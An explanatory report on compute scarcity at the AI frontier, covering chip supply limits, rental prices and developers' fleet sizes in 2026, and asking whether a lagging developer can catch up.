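# Compute scarcity and competition at the AI frontier: can a developer that is behind catch up?

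## What is compute, and why do frontier developers need so much of it?

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models, including the chips and the data centres that house them. It is the biggest expense for companies that build advanced AI, and they want more of it than chipmakers can supply. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its stock market prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer that cannot get enough compute has trouble building a model as good as its rivals' and, if it does build one, has trouble serving it to customers.

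The frontier is the level of the best models at a given date. In December 2026, three developers are there: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (the maker of Gemini). Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX) also run very large fleets of chips but trail those three. The Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), trail them too, and most have far less compute.

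### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs were first built to draw images, but they suit any job that splits into thousands of similar calculations done at once. Nvidia sells most of them. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are more specialised. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that Google customised them for machine learning operations and left out features that Nvidia keeps for other scientific work. Amazon also has its own line of AI chips, called Trainium.

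An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, the industry's yardstick, is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die in the middle does the calculating. Around it are six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though most versions of the H100 use only five of them. Each stack is a pile of memory dies joined by vertical connections, which lets it supply data to the processor fast enough. Memory speed matters a great deal once a model is in service. To produce each piece of an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory, and the processor does nothing useful while it waits for them. The parts are joined in a step called packaging, in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H100, mounts the die and the memory side by side on a shared base with very short connections between them. Finished chips cannot ship if logic dies, memory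 or packaging capacity runs out.

A frontier model needs thousands of chips working together. Manufacturers build the chips into servers and the servers into racks, and a data centre adds the network that connects them, along with storage, power supply and cooling. All this takes a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.5 to allow for everything around them. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas as an example of the size of a single site, with a cost of $32 billion, enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

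### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that startled investors in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second with short, 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 64 years to do the training, and ten thousand would need a little over two days.

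Nobody reaches that speed in practice. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers get between 15 and 35 per cent of the rated peak in ordinary training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Since fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated peak speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, and each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems as about two and a half. The unit is convenient but ignores memory and networking. Denain and Wu point out that the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has worse memory and slower links between chips but the same peak speed, so it still counts as one H100.

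The third unit is the gigawatt, a billion watts, which measures the electricity a fleet can draw. OpenAI has published its capacity only in gigawatts, reporting 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the figures needed to convert that into a number of chips, and a simplified version of the calculation follows.

- An H100, with its share of the server and the equipment around it, draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200 GPU draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s.
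- Epoch reckons that OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every one of the newer kind. Such a group gives 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents and draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts.
- That works out at about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts come to roughly 1.8 million.

Epoch's full model also includes older chips still in service and allows for error in every input. Its estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

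The amount of computing power a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the age of the chips. 1.9 gigawatts would power the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s if all the chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while its electrical capacity grew less than tenfold.

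### Why more compute gives better models

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, a little at a time, until it predicts text well. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer that doubles both needs four times the compute. The larger model can learn more patterns, and the additional text gives it more examples to learn from. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked, and more compute allows more attempts.

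The evidence that more compute improves AI models is empirical, and nobody has a full theory of why it does. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* shows that scores on reasoning tests rise with training compute across several orders of magnitude, as do the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models on competition mathematics. The pattern has held for more than a decade, but IAPS notes that no one knows whether it will continue.

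Returns to compute diminish, however, which matters for any developer trying to catch up. Researchers usually describe the relation as a power law, in which a model's prediction error (or the part of it that training can remove) is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If the power is −0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4 per cent. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11 per cent, and a hundred times cuts it by 21 per cent. A developer with 100,000 chips would need another 100,000 for the first 3.4 per cent cut, 200,000 more for the second and 400,000 more for the third. Each cut is also slightly smaller in absolute terms, because less error remains.

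Small cuts in prediction error have accompanied large changes in what models can do, so developers have kept paying for more compute. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI raised its training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. A rival with half the leader's compute is therefore only one doubling behind, and much more than half as good. One with a tenth of the leader's compute is a bit more than three doublings behind, which is a serious handicap but a smaller one than it sounds. Methods also change, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips for leaders and followers alike.

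### What developers use it for

Developers use compute to run experiments that show which methods work, to do the final training run that produces the model they release, and to run that model for users, which is called inference.

Developers spend surprisingly little of their research compute budget on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which these final runs took 9.6 per cent. Their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending to list in Hong Kong, are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on trials at various sizes, generating artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

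These shares are rough. Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of each final run from the estimated number of operations and a plausible rental price per chip-hour. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12 per cent without the Hailuo models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending. Still, with shares of around a tenth, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up the majority.

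Experiments take this much compute because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers have to test it at larger and larger sizes. A developer that is short of chips can therefore have enough for the final training run and still fall behind, because it has tested fewer ideas to use in that run.

Inference is the use of compute that earns money. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against $5.6 billion in compute costs. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after research took the larger share the year before. Research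 also involves inference, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model over and over.

### What a developer gives up when it runs short

A developer's exposure to a shortage depends partly on who owns the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, while Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and, since May 2026, from SpaceX. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use chips that their parent companies own, and Meta also rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) stresses that Google and Meta need many of their own chips for other things, such as serving cloud customers and running the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of the companies that rent chips to developers also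 compete with them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Around the end of September 2026, it began signing leases for data centres that outside partners will build and manage for its sole use.

When a developer runs out of chips, every remedy has a drawback. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the options: tighter usage limits for customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models, or a worse product. Anthropic chose the first in spring 2026, when it reduced how much customers could use Claude at peak hours.

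By then, developers were also paying more for compute. Epoch AI estimated that the rental price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 per cent over the first months of 2026. A developer can pass such costs on to its customers or absorb them, as Anthropic did. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to capacity that the company rented at short notice.

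Cuts to research are harder to see from outside because companies do not announce experiments they decided not to run, but the budgets of smaller developers give some idea. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on all their research compute in a year. Each spent less than the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs alone in 2024, though lack of money may explain that as much as lack of chips. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a smaller training run. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model DeepSeek set out to match, but labels this estimate speculative.

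Developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so one that gives too few to either will later have weaker models or less revenue to buy chips with. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic rationed its customers at peak hours while research was taking most of its compute. Some of that research may have been hard to interrupt for a few busy hours a day, but the company seems to have preferred limiting use of its current model to slowing work on the next.

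## What limits the supply of AI chips, and is the shortage easing?

The supply of compute depends on logic dies, memory, packaging, and data centres with enough electricity. Each takes a different amount of time to expand, and the scarcest one limits the total supply. In 2023 that was packaging. In 2024 and 2025 it was mostly power for data centres, according to CNAS, and in 2026 it became the chips themselves, as logic wafers and memory both ran short. In late November 2026, rental prices for AI chips started to fall, and investors began to worry about a glut.

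### Logic wafers

A fabrication plant, or fab, makes logic dies by building circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cutting the wafer into dies. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia, Google and most other designers of AI chips depend on it. It names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, and newer processes have smaller numbers. Chip designers are competing most for the 3-nanometre process in 2026, because TSMC uses it for Nvidia's newest chips, called Vera Rubin, and for Google's latest TPUs.

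In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70 per cent of its 3-nanometre capacity. Since late 2025, CNAS reports, it has run those lines near and even above 100 per cent, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, along with all the output of a fourth fab planned for Arizona, which TSMC had not yet started building in May 2026. In November 2025 the company's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what TSMC could make.

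For several years AI chip designers could grow without waiting for new fabs by outbidding smartphone makers for production slots, since smartphones used far more advanced wafers than AI chips did. But the output of AI computing power has been more than tripling each year, and on some production lines it is now reaching the limit of TSMC's total capacity. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Upgrading an existing one is quicker, at about two years by Epoch AI's estimate. The machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the rest of the time is spent installing them and reducing the number of faulty chips to an acceptable level.

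### Memory

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They make it from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so HBM and standard DRAM compete for the same factories. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. If a factory that processes 100 wafers of standard DRAM switches 20 of them to HBM, those 20 wafers yield only as many gigabytes as five to seven wafers of standard DRAM, so the factory's total output in gigabytes falls by around 14 per cent.

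Each generation of AI chips also carries more HBM than the last. Memory makers used to meet growing demand largely by fitting more data on each wafer, but CNAS notes that those gains have stalled over the past decade. Making more memory now requires more fabs, which take years to build.

The price of some kinds of DRAM rose more than sevenfold in 2025, and the price of flash memory, used for long-term storage, rose more than fourfold. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that memory prices as a whole rose sixfold over the year to spring 2026. Industry analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 per cent.

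Memory was still in short supply when chip rental prices began to fall. Ferreira (2026) reported on 23 November, in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, that manufacturers were raising the price of AI servers months after customers had signed contracts for them. The memory shortage had tripled the cost of memory-heavy servers built around ordinary processors.

### Packaging

TSMC also dominates packaging. Nearly every major AI chip uses its method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and in 2023 there was too little CoWoS capacity to meet demand. TSMC has since expanded that capacity a good deal, and by spring 2026 SemiAnalysis was describing it as "tight but easing". Packaging can still limit chip production. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS capacity.

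### Data centres and power

Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon build many large data centres, and specialists such as Crusoe build others. According to Epoch AI, a site with hundreds of thousands of GPUs usually takes one to two years to build, and one that draws more than a gigawatt can take up to three. Supplying the electricity can take longer, because the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to construct. Some developers have therefore turned to generating power on site or reopening closed plants such as Three Mile Island.

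Power was still Microsoft's main worry in late 2025. A few months later, OpenAI's executives said they were now limited by chips rather than power. A company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Some of the 2026 chip shortage may therefore be a delayed effect of the earlier power shortage.

Analysts disagree about how complete the change is. CNAS treats chip production as the tightest limit for 2026. SemiAnalysis seems to date the change later. *Datacenters 2027*, written for the firm in October (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), says memory and logic might become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Both can be right for different companies, since a developer's limit depends on what it has already contracted for.

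Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect builders to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as the world had built up to 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed 25. The evidence favours the higher number, or at least one well above Gerstner's. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses due in 2027, most of them over half finished, and says hundreds of other sites are also well advanced. It also counts roughly $1 trillion in leases that tenants signed in 2026 and cannot cancel. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this forecast and has a stake in the forecast's reputation, but it would be hard to fabricate half-built campuses. Delays are a larger risk to the forecast, and the firm itself lists shortages of labour, equipment, power and capital.

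### Why chipmakers built too little

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the boom in AI spending, but TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than they had in 2022. That lower investment now limits the supply of AI chips.

Chipmakers had just lost heavily by expanding too much. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and when demand for cars returned, other customers had taken their place. Unfinished cars sat on factory lots because they lacked chips worth a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers who feared running short began ordering the same chips twice. Chipmakers expanded to fill those orders, many of which didn't reflect real demand, and ended up with idle capacity. Memory makers were still losing money when demand from AI took off.

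The memory industry has a long history of booms and busts. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and busts bankrupted one after another until three main ones remained. TSMC's Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and that expanding carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

This caution makes sense for chipmakers. TSMC still sells every wafer if it builds too little, and most of the harm falls on the developers that can't get chips. If it builds too much, it is left with an empty fab that cost billions. AI developers can take on some of that risk by paying in advance or signing long contracts, but in 2023 few of them had enough revenue to make such promises believable.

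Manufacturers are investing heavily. TSMC plans to put $165 billion into Arizona, where its first fab is already producing. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not be able to meet demand until 2027. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk that the current expansion in memory will end in overcapacity.

### How lead times grow with scale

A small amount of compute is available almost at once in normal times, while a very large amount may require a factory that does not exist yet. Epoch AI set out the steps in 2025:

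| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

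The wait grows from almost nothing to four or five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, so Epoch AI estimates that each step adds about a year. Longer waits slow growth because investors prefer to fund one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. It would reach $1 trillion around 2030 at that pace, but Epoch AI expects the extra waiting at each stage to delay this until 2035.

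The estimate is rough. The same analysis elsewhere gives the added delay as eight months and calls four plausible. Determined builders can also beat the usual times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown has not reached the leading developers so far. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year in autumn 2026.

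Part of the explanation must be that AI companies could expand into existing capacity, by taking wafers from phone makers and renting data centres that others had built. They can only do that once, and as the spare capacity runs out, the long waits at the bottom of the table start to matter more. In 2026, a small developer could also no longer count on renting GPUs within days, the wait shown at the top of the table, because so few were left.

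### What rents show

Rents for AI chips are a useful test of scarcity because they change faster than factory plans. They normally fall as a chip ages and newer models do the same work more cheaply, but in early 2026 they rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, tracks the price of one-year contracts for the H100, by then an old chip, through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Half the rental companies that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) had none, and customers had already reserved everything due to come online before August or September.

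High memory prices made this worse. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some rental companies delayed or dropped new clusters that would no longer be profitable. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

The turn came in the last week of November, when SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of a broader cooling in prices. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals and so has some interest in talk of scarcity, which makes its change of tone more believable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, collects the details:

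- SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google among others, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100 and H200, from $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12.
- Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5, some 23 per cent below the market rate of $6.53.
- An index of completed deals from the data company Ornn had fallen 24 per cent for the B300, the newer of two main Blackwell chips, since mid-October. Since early November it had fallen 16 per cent for the H200 and about 9 per cent for the B200, the older Blackwell.

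SemiAnalysis has not made its client report public. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) cautions that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed the news and that outsiders did not know why Anthropic was giving up the chips. Anthropic may simply want newer ones. But there were other signs of slack, including a "sudden overhang of supply" described in The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

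Two causes look likely. SpaceX's leases are mostly short, and it has reason to rent out its old chips early because a large batch of Nvidia's next chips is due in 2027. New American rules against Chinese companies using chips in Southeast Asian data centres may also free some of that capacity for other customers.

One month of falling rents is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The H200's rent fell even more steeply in May, from $7 to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*, which also used Ornn's figures. By early November it was back up to nearly $8. Even after its fall, the B200 cost 48 per cent more to rent than in late August. In the week to 28 November, rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose again while the B300's kept falling, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*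 (2026).

Prices from different trackers are also hard to compare. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* put the B200 at $3.82 in private trades in April, 27 per cent below the listed rate. Weeks later, Ornn put the older and slower H200 at $7, before its price began to fall. A change within one index probably reflects a real change in the market, but a gap between two indexes may not reflect a real difference in price.

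### Did large clusters get cheaper too?

There is no good evidence that bulk prices fell. Small customers had been paying SpaceX much more per chip than Anthropic and Google did, and the November cut brought their price down to roughly what those two already paid.

Musk says that rents are falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for large, tightly connected clusters, which is pushing up SpaceX's average (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Fast links matter most in big training runs, where they cut the time that chips spend waiting for each other. The investor Gavin Baker similarly says that companies looking for 1,024 GPUs or more cannot find enough even if they offer more than November's prices (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026).

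Both men have money at stake, since SpaceX rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. They also put the dividing line in different places, perhaps because Musk's cheaper group covers only clusters that can do without fast networking. Musk's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. On 5 December he publicly asked to rent GB300s, Nvidia's rack-sized Blackwell systems, to serve Grok users, so that SpaceX could keep its unrented machines in the Colossus 2 data centre for training. He wanted only equipment that was already running. SpaceX was therefore short of newer chips while it had 50,000 H200s to rent out.

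However, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10 per cent in November, according to 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026). A GB300 rack joins 72 GPUs with very fast links, so the decline is not confined to loosely connected machines. But the average price for one type of chip could fall even while prices for the largest clusters rise.

Most large clusters are outside the short-term market. SemiAnalysis reports that for most of 2026 little capacity was sold on terms under three years, because AI developers and cloud companies had taken nearly all new supply on five-year contracts. A few deals can move prices a lot in such a thin market.

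Five-year contracts are far cheaper than shorter ones. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), builders earn about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a megawatt powers about 480 GB300s, so the shortest contracts work out to about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year ones to between $2.30 and $4.50.

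A landlord accepts a lower price on a five-year contract partly because it can borrow against it. But the gap between five-year and short-term prices is so wide that landlords probably did not expect the short-term prices of autumn 2026 to last. The gap also hurts a developer that is behind and unsure of its revenue, because if it cannot commit for five years, it pays two to four times as much for the same machine.

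### Shortage until 2030, or plenty in 2027?

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Micron's chief executive expects supply to stay well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". These forecasts depend on how long memory fabs take to build and how many wafers HBM uses. Both executives know their companies' building plans better than outsiders do, but they also gain when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts at high prices.

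The argument that AI chips will become plentiful rests mainly on shipments. In June 2026, JPMorgan estimated that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh. Growth would slow from 61 per cent in 2026 to 43 per cent in 2027, a smaller increase than talk of a glut suggests, though each newer chip also does more computing. The estimate also depends on there being enough wafers and memory to make the chips, which Kwak doubts.

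The 23.3 million chips would need 49 gigawatts if each drew as much power as a GB200 GPU, about 2,090 watts. That is almost exactly the capacity SemiAnalysis expects builders to finish in 2027, though the match is partly luck because some of the chips will draw much less power and others more. With only Gerstner's 25 gigawatts, about half the chips would have no power, and power would again be the main constraint, as it was in 2025.

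Whether more chips would end the shortage depends on demand, which nobody can know in advance. Dylan Patel, the SemiAnalysis founder who co-wrote its data centre forecast, told a podcast that compute will stay scarce, as 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人* for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. He argues that each new model widens the range of useful work faster than the world adds computing power. That fits the past year well, but he is extrapolating from a boom, and such extrapolations have misled chipmakers before.

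The forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Memory can stay scarce until 2030 while chip shipments grow every year, as they did in 2026. Customers can pay less for each piece of AI work while developers put every new chip to use. In 2027, a developer that is behind will probably find more chips to rent in small numbers, along with cheap older ones such as the H200s that Anthropic is giving up. Large clusters of the newest chips are likely to stay hard to get for longer, because the leading developers have already signed for so many of them.

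## Who holds the world's AI chips, and who gets more when they are short?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined speed equal to about 20 million H100s. Some were not yet running, because data centres take weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

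Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But ownership is a poor guide to who can build the best models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. In September 2026 Epoch AI therefore published estimates of what each developer could use, whoever owned the chips. They are in millions of H100-equivalents:

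| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 per cent range, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the working total if that was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million. Other companies used the rest for smaller language models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems.

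The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI is much surer that Anthropic was behind OpenAI, although its figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reason to guess low, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which points to an even smaller fleet, unless much of the capacity arrived late in the year or Amazon's Trainium chips were cheap. Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres are the best check. They put 470,000 H100-equivalents at the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, and probably another 200,000 at a site in Mississippi. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is believable.

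The two companies' figures are also counted differently. Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, which make up about a tenth of its total. OpenAI's leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which could increase its total by as much as a quarter. The gap between the two companies would be wider if their chips were counted the same way.

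### Why Google's chips are not all DeepMind's

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, nearly three times what OpenAI used. Epoch AI gets from there to DeepMind's much smaller figure in a few steps:

- Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, three quarters of them in its own TPUs.
- About 69 per cent were running, or 3.42 million.
- Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that 35 per cent of this half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57 per cent of the other half. That averages 46 per cent.
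- 46 per cent of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million.

Only the split between cloud and everything else comes from Google. Epoch AI says the other two shares are largely guesswork and that DeepMind might have had between a third and two thirds of the working fleet. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepMind's training and research alone took 40 per cent. If so, DeepMind's share was probably higher than Epoch AI's estimate, because serving its models to many consumers also takes chips.

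The same adjustments reduce Meta's 2.31 million H100-equivalents to about a million. Roughly a quarter were not yet running, and about half of the rest were used to select which posts and advertisements to show users. Meta depends on advertising revenue, so it can't give all of those chips to its researchers. But it can move some, and it appears to have done so after Mark Zuckerberg promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" in 2025. A lab inside a rich company can therefore draw on chips that an independent lab doesn't have, provided its parent is willing to give up the other income they would earn.

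### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates for all five developers in 2026, but filings and reported plans give some idea. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Google keeps some of these chips and rents or sells others, many of them to Anthropic.

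Anthropic plans to reach 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to figures Parekh cites from The Information. Its 2025 fleet provided about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would be about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips would raise that number. Some forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI each to end 2026 with 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would more or less close the gap between them. OpenAI has the larger long-term plan, with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030.

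SpaceX had AI chips equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s by mid-year. Its lease to Anthropic left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and a second lease, to Google, takes another 280,000 from October. SpaceXAI may therefore have had little more compute in the autumn than at the start of the year, depending on how many new chips SpaceX had switched on by then.

### How suppliers choose between buyers

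Short-term chip rentals go roughly to whoever will pay most, with the price rising until the remaining buyers want no more than is available. Factory output is mostly not allocated this way, because TSMC and the memory makers commit much of it in long contracts. CNAS notes that further capacity is then unavailable at any price.

In 2026, Google reportedly missed its target for TPU production because it had not reserved enough manufacturing capacity, though it almost certainly had the money to do so. TSMC also refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Google's output still grew very fast, as the third-quarter shipments show, but it would have grown faster if Google had ordered earlier.

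Developers that rent compute have the same problem one step further down the supply chain. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several of them said in spring 2026 they feared they had bought too little compute or failed to secure the chips and power they needed. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free chips for other work. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts of compute in the eleven months to September, at a possible cost of $517 billion over about a decade, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力* (龙).

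Paying for the chips in advance would reassure suppliers even more, but no independent developer has enough cash to do this. Anthropic found lenders to pay instead. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, which borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

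TSMC also considers how reliable a buyer is. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for Apple even though AI companies might pay more, because Apple has bought reliably for years and will presumably still want phone chips if the AI boom ends. Nvidia made a similar choice in March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of its H200 chips to China. It moved the production capacity to Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders. These choices make sense for the supplier but are bad for a newcomer whose future orders are hard to predict.

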